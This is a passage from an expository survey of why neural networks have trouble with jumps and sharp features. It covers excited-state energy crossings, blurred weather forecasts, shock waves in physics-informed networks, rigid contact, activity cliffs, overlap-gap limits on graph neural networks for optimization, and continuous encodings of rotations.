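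These networks had added a bump to a smooth surface, so not all their errors come from excessive smoothness. The test concentrated on the directions in which the models' curvature was lowest, so it provides little evidence of how common the errors are overall. A newer model, SevenNet-Omni, avoided the false ridge in all three crystals the researchers tested it on. For doubtful cases, they recommend two extra DFT calculations along the suspect direction. These calculations showed that 9 of 12 predicted ridges were false.

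### Where two energy surfaces meet

When a molecule absorbs light, its electrons move to a state of higher energy. Each state has its own energy surface, and two surfaces can touch at a point called a conical intersection, where the molecule can drop back to the lower state. Here the target itself has a sharp point. A simple model is the matrix with rows (x, y) and (y, −x), where x and y describe the positions of the atoms. The energies are its eigenvalues:

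E₁ = −√(x² + y²) and E₂ = +√(x² + y²)

Every entry of the matrix varies smoothly, but along the line y = 0 the energies are −|x| and |x|, which both have a kink at zero. *Latent unified smooth Hamiltonians for excited state chemistry* (Juergens, Stöhr and colleagues, 2026) explains that a smooth network predicting E₁ and E₂ separately rounds off these kinks. The network may leave a gap where the energy surfaces should touch, or predict a lower energy for the higher state than for the lower one.

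The remedy is to learn smooth quantities and compute the energies from them. In the example, the sum of the energies is 0 and their product is −(x² + y²), and both are smooth. Barrett, Ortner and Westermayr (2025), in *Transferable Machine Learning Potential X-MACE for Excited States using Integrated DeepSets*, trained a network to predict learned quantities of this type, which do not depend on the order of the energies. A second network turns them into a matrix whose eigenvalues are the predicted energies. For a small nitrogen-containing ion, the error in the gap near a crossing fell from 0.501 to 0.275 eV. A version with 16 internal features also had lower energy errors than an ordinary model with 128. The data were the same, so the kinks evidently made the original target harder to fit.

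Barrett and colleagues still found their largest errors near crossings. If both energies are 0 and the predicted product is off by only 0.0001, the predicted gap is 0.02 eV. Juergens and colleagues predict the matrix directly. Their model located a crossing in thymine, a building block of DNA, although the training data contained no crossing between those two states. A quantum-chemical check at that point gave a gap of only 0.003 eV. In azobenzene, a molecule that changes shape in light, the predicted energies of some twisted crossings were off by up to 1.8 eV. The researchers attribute this mainly to a shortage of twisted examples, which a better representation does not fix.

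### A storm in two places

Weather fields are mostly smooth, yet some networks give blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring 40 mm of rain to either town A or town B, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. A network forecasts a mm for A and b mm for B. Its expected squared error is

½·[(a − 40)² + b²] + ½·[a² + (b − 40)²]

The average squared error is smallest at a = b = 20, where it equals 800. A forecast that puts the whole storm in A has an error of 0 half the time and 3,200 the other half, or 1,600 on average. Minimizing squared error therefore produces a forecast of light rain in both towns, which is certain not to happen. Minimizing absolute error gives the median instead of the mean. With three equally likely towns, the median is 0 in each, so the forecast contains no storm.

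A method that could represent any jump would also do best by forecasting 20 mm in both places, so the network's continuity is not the cause. More training data would not help if today's observations are not enough to determine where the storm will go. Small features blur the most because their positions become uncertain first, so forecasts lose fine detail as they extend further ahead.

A generative model also takes random numbers as input and gives a different forecast each time, with the storm in A in some runs and in B in others. A suitable score is the forecasts' average distance from the outcome minus half the average distance between two forecasts, where lower is better. In town A, a fixed forecast of 20 mm scores 20, while forecasts that are 0 mm half the time and 40 mm the other half score 20 − 10 = 10. A model trained on this score therefore does better by keeping both possibilities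 than by averaging them.

*Beyond the record* (2026) reports that AI models now rival or outperform the leading physics-based weather system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on standard benchmarks. How well they forecast record-breaking weather is more disputed. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that ECMWF's high-resolution physics model forecasts records much more often than AI models that aim at a mean or median. The physics model therefore tends to score better when researchers test only days on which a record occurred, but a model that forecast a record every day would miss none on that test. AI models generally score better when false alarms are penalized more than misses.

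Much of this disagreement is about calibration, or how forecast values correspond to what happens. A model that never forecasts more than 20 mm of rain can still be useful if a 20 mm forecast reliably signals a storm. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a score that adjusts for such differences. By this score, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at thresholds corresponding to records.

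Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that generative and other probabilistic models beat ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts on record heat over land, in every region and at every forecast length tested. *Beyond the record* reports the same for most weather variables. A record by definition has no local precedent in the training data, so the models extrapolated successfully. This may be partly because a record in one place is ordinary weather in another, and a network that applies similar rules everywhere can use what it learned elsewhere.

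### Shock waves

Some physical laws turn smooth starting conditions into jumps. A standard example is Burgers' equation,

q_t + q·q_x = 0

where q_t is the rate at which q changes over time and q_x is its slope along a line. Each value of q travels at a speed equal to q. Suppose that q starts at 1 for x below 0, falls steadily to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. The high values catch up with the low ones, so after time t the slope is only 1 − t wide. At t = 1 it becomes a jump, or shock, which then moves at speed ½. *Coupled Integral PINN for Discontinuity* (2024) describes the same steepening in compressed gases.

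A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes time t and position x as inputs and returns q. Its loss is the average square of q_t + q·q_x at many sampled points, plus the error in the starting conditions. It trains without solved examples, so scarce data cannot explain its trouble with shocks. Limits on what the network can represent cannot explain it either, because a narrow ramp approximates a jump with a small average error.

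The loss is the main problem. Give the network a ramp of width w that falls from 1 to 0 and moves at the correct speed of ½. On the ramp, q_x is −1/w and q_t is 1/(2w), so the equation is off by (½ − q)/w. Squaring this and adding it up along the line gives

1/(12w)

The loss is 0.83 for a ramp of width 0.1 and 83 for a width of 0.001, so it rises as the network gets closer to the true solution. If the sampled points all miss the narrow ramp, the loss at those points is zero whatever the shock's speed. *Weak and entropy physics-informed neural networks for conservation laws* (2026) lists the resulting errors, including blurred shocks that move too slowly. *Non-diffusive neural network method for hyperbolic conservation laws* (2024) also says that the formulation of the law matters more than the smoothness of the network's units.

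Burgers' equation also has a form that uses no slopes, so it remains valid at a jump. The amount of q in any interval changes only by what flows in at one end and out at the other, and the flow is q²/2. With q = 1 on the left and q = 0 on the right, the inflow is ½ and the outflow is 0. The amount grows at the speed of the shock, so the speed must be ½. An entropy condition is also needed to exclude a jump up from 0 to 1, which would balance the flow too, although in reality such a step spreads out into a gentle slope.

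Gao, Huang and Di (2026), in *Efficient Weak-Entropy PINN for Solving Hyperbolic Conservation Laws*, built both requirements into the loss. Their networks resolved sharp shocks and shock collisions in one and two dimensions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CLINN*, added the rule for the shock's speed to the loss. *Non-diffusive neural network method for hyperbolic conservation laws* instead uses a separate network for each side of the shock and another for its path, so no network has to produce a jump.

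In operator learning, a network learns from solved examples to turn any starting condition into the later solution, so its loss can compare the predicted and true solutions directly. In 2022, however, Samuel Lanthaler and colleagues proved that designs whose output is a weighted sum of a fixed set of learned curves approximate moving shocks inefficiently. Such a sum needs many terms to reproduce a jump at every position where a shock can appear. Designs that combine their parts nonlinearly, such as Fourier neural operators, avoid this limit. Barron reached a similar conclusion when he compared fitted units with functions chosen in advance.

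### Rigid contact

When a die hits a table, its velocity changes within a tiny fraction of a second. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, isolated the effect of this abruptness by simulating a rolling 10-centimeter cube at three levels of contact stiffness. The cube sank 40 mm into the ground at the softest setting and 12 mm at the hardest. They kept the mass, friction, amount of data and measurement noise the same. They then trained networks to predict the cube's next velocity from its recent motion, tuning the training settings separately for each stiffness.

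Hard contact is difficult to predict even with perfect knowledge of the physics, because a small error in the measured position can decide whether the cube has already hit the ground. Parmar and colleagues therefore split the test error into three parts:

test error = simulator's error + (training error − simulator's error) + (test error − training error)

The networks' error has three parts. The first is the error the true simulator makes when it starts from the same noisy measurements. It rose from 0.003 for soft contact to 0.084 for hard contact, but explained only about half of the networks' training error on hard contact. The second part, a training failure, was nearly ten times as large for hard contact as for soft when data were plentiful. The third, a generalization failure, was also about ten times as large.

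More data helped much less with hard contact than with soft. Increasing the training data from 50 to 5,000 rolls reduced the third part more than a hundredfold for soft contact but less than tenfold for hard contact. In predictions over 50 time steps, networks trained on 5,000 hard rolls did worse than those trained on 50 soft ones. The best settings included a penalty on large weights for soft contact but not for hard contact, as one would expect if a preference for gradual functions was hindering learning.

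Near an impact, the prediction that minimizes squared error is an average over the possible outcomes, but the simulator predicts only one. The simulator is therefore not quite the best possible predictor, and the networks may be even further from the optimum than these figures suggest. Real objects are also much stiffer than the stiffest setting tested. On the other hand, the experiment covers a single cube with no robot acting on it, and networks and training methods have improved since 2021.

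The paper discusses remedies but does not test them. One is to train a network to correct an imperfect simulator, but if the simulator puts the impact in the wrong place, the network has to cancel one jump and create another. A second remedy is ContactNets, an earlier method by the same researchers, which learns the objects' shapes and friction and uses a physics solver to compute the impact. The distance between a corner and the ground varies smoothly even though the velocity jumps at impact, so the network again learns a smooth quantity and a fixed calculation produces the jump. The method requires considerable knowledge of the system and covers only dry friction and impacts without bounce.

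### Activity cliffs

An activity cliff is a pair of similar molecules with very different effects, contrary to what drug designers usually expect. *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* notes that replacing a single atom can change how strongly a molecule binds to its target by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. A factor of 1,000 is a difference of 3 on the usual logarithmic scale. If a network's representation places the two molecules 0.1 apart, the predicted strength must change with a slope of 30 between them to be right for both.

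van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 methods on molecules that act on 30 biological targets, mostly proteins. All of them struggled with cliffs, and older methods that use hand-designed molecular descriptors did better than more complex deep networks. The researchers later discovered that a software error had mislabeled some cliff pairs when dividing the data into training and test sets. In their 2023 correction, they retrained the models and reached the same conclusions.

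Decision trees and other older methods also had difficulty, so the continuity of neural networks cannot be the whole explanation. The datasets are also small. One has 659 molecules and another has 3,097, although about a quarter of the molecules in the first and nearly half in the second belong to a cliff pair. The representation matters too, because molecules are separate objects with no natural distance between them. Two molecules with nearly identical diagrams may fit very differently into a protein, and a description that included the fit could place them far apart.

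*Improving hit discovery by integrating activity cliff sensitivity into active learning* lists several attempted remedies. Contrastive training pushes the internal representations of two molecules apart if their strengths differ, and curriculum learning introduces the cliff molecules gradually. Both can make better use of cliffs in the training data, but neither supplies the missing information when the data contain only one side of a cliff. An active-learning system, which chooses the molecules to measure next, addresses that gap more directly by searching for cliffs.

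## Combinatorial optimization: small changes that move the solution

Suppose two separate routes lead from a warehouse to a shop. The first costs 10.0 and the second 10.1, so the first is best. If roadworks add 0.2 to the first, the lowest cost rises by only 0.1, but the best route changes completely.

The lowest cost is a continuous function of the two route costs a and b, and a small ReLU network can compute it exactly:

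min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

However many routes there are, if no route's cost changes by more than 0.2, neither does the lowest cost. But the best route changes abruptly wherever a = b. A network can therefore predict the cost of the best solution well and still be bad at producing that solution.

The jump would do little harm if the network kept recommending the old route, which is only 0.1 worse than the new one. But a continuous output can't switch routes without passing through the values in between, and half of one route plus half of another is not a route. Such cases are common in combinatorial optimization, the search for the best combination of many discrete choices. Thirty yes-or-no choices allow about a billion combinations, and practical problems often have thousands of choices.

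### The average of two good solutions

A graph is a set of nodes with connections between some of them, and an independent set is a group of nodes with no connections between them. If the nodes are exams and a connection means that two exams share a student, an independent set is a group of exams that can take place at the same time. The usual task is to find the largest independent set.

In a ring of four nodes, the largest independent sets (sets with no two nodes connected) are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. With a 1 for each chosen node and a 0 for the rest, they are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). If the training data give each answer half the time, training on squared error favors the average, (½, ½, ½, ½). Rounding the halves up selects all four nodes, which are not independent, and rounding them down selects none.

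The storm forecast was blurred because the future was uncertain. Here the graph contains all the necessary information, and both answers are right.

One remedy is to train on the quality of the solution instead of on example answers. Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, gave each node i a probability p_i of belonging to the set. For the ring, their loss is

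−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) + 2·(p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₃p₄ + p₄p₁)

The first part rewards every chosen node, and the second penalizes choosing both ends of a connection. The loss is −2 for either correct answer and 0 for their average, four probabilities of ½, so training no longer favors averaging the answers. Training can still get stuck at four probabilities of ¼, where every slope is zero but the loss is only −½. The nodes of a ring are all connected in the same way, so a network that treats identical nodes identically gives them all the same probability, and ¼ is the best it can do. Schuetz and colleagues give each node different random numbers as its input, so the network can assign different probabilities. After training, they round each probability to 0 or 1.

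### When good solutions lie far apart

In some large random problems, any two good solutions are either nearly the same or, like the two routes, very different. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) defines this precisely. A solution is near-optimal if its objective value is within some margin of the best. The problem has the overlap gap property if any two near-optimal solutions differ either in at most ν₁ choices or in at least ν₂, where ν₂ is larger than ν₁. The property matters only if some near-optimal solutions differ in at least ν₂ choices.

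One of Gamarnik's examples is dividing items with random weights into two groups whose totals are as equal as possible. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide 100 items. Suppose a good split must be so even that a random split qualifies with a probability of only 2⁻⁷⁵. Then about 2²⁵ splits, or 34 million, are good.

About 2¹²⁶ pairs of splits place exactly five items differently. The probability that both splits in a pair are good is roughly 2⁻¹⁵⁰, because at this tiny scale the two requirements are almost independent. The expected number of good pairs is therefore about 2⁻²⁴, so there is almost certainly none. For pairs that differ in 50 placements, the same calculation gives about 2⁴⁶. Two different good splits therefore almost always differ in more than ten placements. The best known fast method, which Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp proposed in 1982, leaves a difference between the totals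 exponentially larger than the smallest possible.

### Why a stable algorithm cannot cross the gap

An algorithm is stable if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. Gamarnik's survey explains why such an algorithm fails when there is a gap.

Suppose a problem consists of 100 random numbers, and we replace them one at a time with new ones. After 100 steps, none of the original numbers remain. We run the algorithm at every step and count the choices in which its answer differs from its first answer. The count starts at 0. Suppose that every good solution to the last problem differs from the first answer in at least 30 choices, since the two problems are unrelated. Suppose also that the gap holds across the whole sequence, so that a good solution to any of the problems differs from the first answer in at most 10 choices or at least 30.

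If the algorithm is stable enough to change at most 5 choices per step, the count cannot go from 10 or less to 30 or more in one step. At some step the count must be between 11 and 29, where no good solution exists, so the algorithm fails on at least one problem in the sequence.

*Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026) lists several extensions of this argument. Some follow many solutions at once, others exclude branching patterns of solutions, and related arguments apply to online algorithms, which must make each choice before seeing the rest of the input.

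Many practical methods are stable. Gamarnik, Jagannath and Wein (2020), in *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits, Low-Degree Polynomials, and Langevin Dynamics*, proved it for polynomials of low degree in the input, for logic circuits with few layers, and for gradient descent with added noise if it runs for a limited time. (Here gradient descent adjusts the solution itself, not the weights of a network.)

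A network with a moderate Lipschitz constant is stable by definition, and it can stay stable when its outputs are rounded. Suppose each output between 0 and 1 becomes a 1 if it exceeds a randomly chosen threshold and a 0 otherwise. An output that moves from 0.50 to 0.51 then has only a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, so small changes in the outputs flip few choices. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (Huang and Sellke, 2025) applies this kind of rounding to a problem from physics with N two-way choices and random interactions between them. The task is to find a solution that gets noticeably worse if almost any single choice changes. Exponentially many such solutions exist, but for any algorithm with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the probability of finding one shrinks exponentially with N.

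A network with an enormous Lipschitz constant escapes this theorem, but such steep functions are also hard to train.

### Graph networks see only their neighborhood

A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node, and each layer updates that list by combining it with the lists of the node's neighbors. If every node has three neighbors, a node's output after two layers depends on at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes. Adding or removing one connection can therefore change only a few outputs, even in a graph of a million nodes, so the network is stable whatever its weights are.

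Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, applies this to independent sets. In a large random graph with n nodes and d neighbors per node, the largest independent set has about 2n·ln(d)/d nodes when d is large. A greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks a random remaining node and deletes its neighbors finds a set half that size. In the limit of large d, a graph neural network whose depth does not grow with the graph cannot do better than half. In the first version of this result, Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan ruled out only sets larger than about 85% of the optimum. Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág lowered the limit to half by considering many solutions at once.

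The limit holds for any width, any weights and any training method, so it is a representation failure. Adding layers as the graph grows can avoid the limit.

Maximum cut is the task of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between them. Whether there is a gap depends on the kind of graph. On ordinary random graphs, researchers suspect there is no gap, and a message-passing method, in which nodes repeatedly exchange numbers with their neighbors, comes close to the optimum when d is large. If each connection instead joins four nodes, or any larger even number, a gap exists and fixed-depth networks fall short of the optimum.

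The limit of one half is a poor guide to graphs of practical size. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) tested random graphs with 10,000 nodes and an average of 100 neighbors. The formula predicts a largest set of about 920 nodes and a greedy one of 460. A greedy algorithm that always takes the node with the fewest remaining neighbors found a set of 614 nodes, 91% of the 671 found by the best solver. Gamarnik also notes that a gap is harder to prove for small values of d, such as 5.

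### A dispute over greedy search

Schuetz and colleagues tested a two-layer graph network on graphs with up to a million nodes, training it from scratch on each graph. The independent sets it found reached 92% of a theoretical upper bound on random graphs with three neighbors per node, and 88% on those with five. On standard maximum-cut problems, its results were typically within about 1% of the best known. They concluded that the network matched or outperformed existing solvers.

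Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, objected that the comparison had left out the obvious alternatives. A greedy algorithm that repeatedly takes the node with the fewest remaining neighbors found sets 6% larger than the network's at d = 5. On a million nodes it was more than 10,000 times faster, although the network's time included a slow routine for checking the solution. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time, reached 98% of the bound for both values of d, close to the estimated optimum of 99%.

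Boettcher (2022), in *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms*, made the same objection for maximum cut. A random division of a graph with n nodes and three neighbors per node cuts 0.75n connections, and the network cut 1.28n. Boettcher found that the network's gain over the random division was more than 15% below the optimum, hardly better than the result of moving one node at a time for as long as this increased the cut. Continuing for another 5n moves, some of which reduced the cut, brought the shortfall down to about 6%. A 15% shortfall in the gain is only about a 7% shortfall in the total number of connections cut, so the choice of measure explains part of the disagreement.

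Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied to the criticism about independent sets by switching to a different type of graph layer and a higher penalty. This raised the result on graphs with three neighbors per node to about 94.7%, level with the greedy algorithm, but left a small gap on graphs with five. They also replaced the slow checking routine. In a second reply (2023), they raised the cut from 1.28n to 1.337n and acknowledged that Boettcher's extended search was still about 2% better. They argued that greedy methods naturally do well on sparse graphs, and cited their own results on coloring dense graphs, where a graph network beat greedy search.

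The critics were right about the problems they tested, but the overlap gap probably did not cause the network's shortfall there. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi point out that good independent sets start to form separate clusters only above 16 neighbors per node, and they recommend testing on graphs above that threshold. Annealing came within 1% of the optimum on the graphs in dispute. A new type of layer also improved the results, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from the design and training of the first network.

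### An easy problem with a gap

The gap limits stable methods, but it does not prove that a problem is hard. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, showed this with the problem of finding the shortest path between two nodes of a random graph. Two near-shortest paths that shared half their connections would separate and meet again, forming a short loop near one of the endpoints. Random graphs of this kind have few short loops, so two near-shortest paths are almost always either identical or nearly separate. Standard algorithms still find a shortest path quickly because they are not stable and can switch to a different path after a single change to the graph.

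Random parity constraints were already one known exception. They have a gap, but Gaussian elimination solves them easily. Researchers had mostly dismissed this case because of its special algebraic structure, which the shortest-path problem lacks.

Li and Schramm also pointed out that the argument proved only that a stable algorithm fails somewhere in a sequence of problems. If the sequence has 1,000 problems and the algorithm fails on 1% of random ones, it will probably fail somewhere even without a gap, so there is no contradiction. The argument therefore ruled out only algorithms that almost never fail, although users would accept a much lower success rate.

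They showed that a polynomial can find a short path with a probability that approaches 1, although the gap rules out a near-perfect success rate for polynomials of any fixed degree. Multiplying the 0-or-1 entries for a path's connections gives 1 only if all of them are present. Adding up these products over all paths of the right length that use a given connection shows whether that connection lies on a short path. The degree of this polynomial is the length of the path, which grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of nodes.

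Two months later, Huang and Sellke answered much of this concern. They showed that if an algorithm succeeds on a single problem with probability q, it succeeds on all K problems of a suitable sequence with probability at least roughly q^K. For q = ½ and K = 20, that is about one in a million. If the probability that the gap is absent is lower than that, no stable algorithm can have a success rate of ½.

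For large independent sets in sparse random graphs, the probability that the gap is absent shrinks exponentially with the number of nodes. Huang and Sellke could therefore prove that the success probability of low-degree polynomials goes to zero. In the shortest-path problem, the gap is absent whenever a single connection joins the two endpoints, which happens too often for the argument to work. Huang and Sellke suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if the gap is absent with probability p, finding a solution may take time that grows as a power of 1/p. They acknowledge that Gaussian elimination breaks this rule too.

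The gap also has to apply to all good solutions, not just typical ones. A binary perceptron is a single artificial neuron whose weights are each +1 or −1, and the task is to find weights that correctly classify a set of random patterns. Nearly all solutions are thought to be isolated, which means each differs from every other solution in a sizable fraction of the weights. Yet fast algorithms find solutions when there are at most a tenth as many patterns as weights.

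The likely explanation is that a tiny minority of solutions form large connected clusters, and the algorithms end up there. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) describes message-passing methods that exploit such rare regions. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that a stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one. Even a stable algorithm designed to look for isolated solutions succeeds at most about 84% of the time. Gong and colleagues consider this evidence that finding isolated solutions is hard, because algorithms for easy random problems usually succeed almost every time.

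### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had asked for harder tests and later helped provide them in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026), which used random satisfiability problems. Each variable is true or false, and each constraint is a short list of conditions, such as "x₂ or not x₅ or x₆", at least one of which must hold. More constraints per variable make a problem harder. With four variables in each constraint, solutions typically exist up to 9.93 constraints per variable.

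The table gives the share of solvable problems with up to 256 variables that each method solved. The last column is the estimated number of constraints per variable at which the method stops working on very large problems.

| Method | Solved, 3 variables per constraint | Solved, 4 variables per constraint | Limit, 4 variables per constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused local search | 99.98% | 95.15% | 9.8 |
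| Simulated annealing | 98.75% | 82.61% | 9.5 |
| QuerySAT (graph network) | 92.38% | 66.57% | 9.1 |
| NeuroSAT (graph network) | 84.48% | 47.52% | at most 8.1 |

The networks' accuracy fell on problems with 1,024 variables, four times the largest size in their training data, so their weakness is partly a failure to generalize. Gamarnik's limit for fixed depth does not apply here, because Skenderi and colleagues let the number of passes through the network grow with the problem. NeuroSAT solved more problems this way than with a small fixed number of passes. One network slightly outperformed annealing on small three-color problems, where connected nodes must have different colors, solving 92% to annealing's 90%.

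Wu and colleagues tested newer networks on independent sets. They trained each one on 4,000 random graphs and tested it on graphs of the same kind, which should favor learning. These are the average sizes of the sets found:

| Method | 100 nodes, 10 neighbors | 1,000 nodes, 100 neighbors | 3,000 nodes, 30 neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReduMIS (classical solver) | 30.5 | 66.6 | 493.1 |
| LwD (learned, adds several nodes at a time) | 30.4 | 63.9 | 473.3 |
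| Greedy, fewest neighbors first | 29.3 | 60.6 | 451.9 |
| LTFT (learned, adds one node at a time) | 28.6 | 60.9 | 449.0 |
| DIFUSCO (diffusion model) | 30.3 | 55.4 | 413.4 |

ReduMIS ran on a single processor thread, while the networks ran on powerful graphics processors. The methods differed only slightly on small graphs, and nearly all of them did about equally well on two collections of real graphs, probably because those graphs are easy.

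To see why the networks fell behind, Wu and colleagues compared their choices with those of the greedy algorithm. On most of the denser random graphs, LTFT chose a node with the fewest remaining neighbors in over 85% of its steps, so it had largely learned greedy search. DIFUSCO proposes a whole set at once and made little use of that rule. Adding a simple local search enlarged its sets on the 3,000-node graphs from 413 to 443 nodes, still fewer than greedy search found without that help. ReduMIS can remove nodes it has already chosen, while LwD and LTFT never do, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

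The gap is even wider on practical problems. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 machine-learning methods with the best classical solvers on eight kinds of problem, including routing, scheduling and placing facilities. Each method had one hour per problem. LEHD, a network that plans tours through a list of cities, had come within 0.72% of the best tours on a standard artificial test. On FrontierCO, its average gap was 10% on the easier problems and 77% on the hard ones, which have up to ten million cities.

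A run that produced no valid solution counted as a gap of 100%, so the average gaps can reflect running out of time or memory as well as poor tours. Networks ran out of memory on four of the eight kinds of problem. The test problems also differed in size and structure from the artificial training data, so these results can't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from the instability of the solutions.

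### Networks inside solvers

A network can guide a classical solver instead of producing the whole solution itself. Many classical solvers begin by allowing fractional choices, which makes the problem easy. If a choice comes out as 0.5, the solver splits the problem into one version where that choice is 0 and another where it is 1. It repeats this, discarding any version whose fractional solution is already worse than the best whole-number solution found so far. Several methods in FrontierCO use a network to pick which choice to split on next, and others use one to pick which part of an existing solution the solver should rework.

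Having a network score a solver's options suits a continuous function better than having it predict the solution directly. If two options have nearly equal scores, either will usually do. A poor choice wastes time, but the solver still checks every constraint, and its discrete steps make the jump from one solution to another.

The measured benefits of neural networks are modest so far. Feng and colleagues found that networks can improve simple heuristics, but the best classical solvers still performed substantially better overall on all eight kinds of problem. The exceptions were mainly solver programs written by language models, which sometimes beat the best classical solver but varied widely in quality. For independent sets, Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 benchmark by Maximilian Böther and others in which networks guided a tree search no better than traditional rules did.

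Wu and colleagues suggest a different division of labor, in which a network could choose a small number of nodes at the start and leave the rest to greedy search. They arranged the nodes of each finished solution in the order a greedy algorithm would have taken them. The best solvers departed from the greedy rule mostly in the first third of the nodes and largely followed it after that.

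## Encoding a problem so that the target becomes smooth

The same problem can have a smooth target or one with jumps, depending on how it is encoded. In several earlier examples, a network learned a smooth quantity and a fixed calculation then produced the jump. The energies of excited molecules came from a smooth matrix, and a physics solver turned a smooth distance into an impact.

### Angles and rotations

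Suppose a network has to read the direction of a compass needle from a photograph. Needles at 359 and 1 degrees look almost the same, but the two numbers are 358 apart. A continuous network has to drop from 359 to 1 as the needle turns a couple of degrees, giving every wrong answer in between. If the photographs are slightly blurred and the right answer is 359 half the time and 1 the other half, training on squared error favors the average, 180, which is due south even though the needle points almost due north.

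To fix this, the network can output a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). The two directions become (0.9998, −0.0175) and (0.9998, 0.0175), which are only 0.035 apart, and their average points due north. A fixed formula turns the point back into an angle. The jump from 359 to 0 happens inside that formula, so the network doesn't have to learn it.

No continuous encoding can distinguish all directions with a single number. The difference between the number for a direction and the number for the opposite direction changes sign after half a turn, so it is zero somewhere along the way. At that point, two opposite directions share the same number.

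Rotations in three dimensions have a similar problem. Quaternions, a popular encoding, use four numbers. A turn by θ about the vertical axis becomes (0, 0, sin(θ/2), cos(θ/2)). A full turn brings the object back to where it began, but takes the quaternion from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0, −1). Every rotation has two quaternions with opposite signs, so the encoding needs a rule for choosing one. If the rule is to keep the last number positive, the quaternion jumps from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, −1, 0) at half a turn.

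Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that no other way of encoding rotations as four numbers avoids such jumps. Opposite quaternions represent the same rotation, so the rotations form the same shape as the set of all lines through the origin of four-dimensional space. By a standard theorem of topology, this shape fits into five dimensions without tearing or overlapping itself, but not into four.

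Their preferred encoding uses six numbers. A rotation matrix has three columns, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and the encoding keeps the first two. A network's output will rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so a fixed calculation repairs it:

1. Scale the first vector to length 1.
2. Subtract from the second vector its component along the first, then scale the result to length 1.
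3. Compute the third column as the cross product of the first two, which is perpendicular to both.

For example, the outputs (2, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0) become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the third column is (0, 0, 1). The calculation fails only if either vector is zero or the two are parallel.

In the simplest test, a network received a rotation matrix and output an encoding of it, which a fixed formula converted back into a matrix. On 100,000 random rotations, no error exceeded 2 degrees with the six-number encoding or a five-number variant. With quaternions and two encodings based on angles, all of which are discontinuous, most errors were below 25 degrees, but some reached 180. Average errors with these three encodings were up to 6 to 14 times as high.

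In a harder test, the network had to predict the rotation between two sets of points on the surface of an airplane. With the six-number encoding, about 95% of errors were below 5 degrees, while with Euler angles (three successive turns about fixed axes), about 10% were above 25 degrees. Continuity evidently helps, but it is not all that matters, because the five-number encoding is also continuous and did worse than the six-number one. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its more complicated formula distorts the gradients. Predicting all nine entries of the matrix and repairing them only after training also gave larger errors than the six-number encoding.

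The right encoding depends on the inputs as well as the outputs, because symmetry in the inputs can bring the jump back. A plain square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its photograph is unchanged even though the recorded angle has changed by 90 degrees. *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Xiang and Li, 2020) reports that continuous encodings also fail with such symmetries, and proposes using an ensemble of networks. For the square, (cos 4θ, sin 4θ) would also work, because it takes the same value at all four angles that look alike.

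### Sine and cosine inputs

A network can store a picture by learning to map each pixel's position to its color. It has only two inputs, but the color may change sharply between neighboring pixels. An ordinary ReLU network blurs the picture because of spectral bias.

Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, first replace the position v with a list of waves,

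cos(2πb₁·v), sin(2πb₁·v), cos(2πb₂·v), sin(2πb₂·v), …

where each b is a frequency. The network then treats two positions as similar if their waves are similar. For one frequency b, multiplying the sines and the cosines of two positions and adding the results gives cos(2πb·(v₁ − v₂)). For two positions 0.01 apart, this is 0.998 at b = 1, 0.81 at b = 10 and 0 at b = 25. Higher frequencies pull neighboring positions apart.

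The earlier example with two training points shows how this speeds up learning. There the kernel had K₁₁ = K₂₂ = 0.505 and K₁₂ = 0.495, and the difference between the two answers took about 4,600 steps to learn. If the new inputs lower K₁₂ to 0.25, the eigenvalue for the difference rises from 0.01 to 0.255, and learning it takes about 180 steps. Learning the average slows only from 44 steps to about 59.

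Tancik and colleagues trained a small network on a quarter of each picture's pixels and tested it on the rest. They also used indirect measurements to reconstruct medical scans and photographed scenes. The scores are in decibels, and a score 10 decibels higher means one-tenth the mean squared error.

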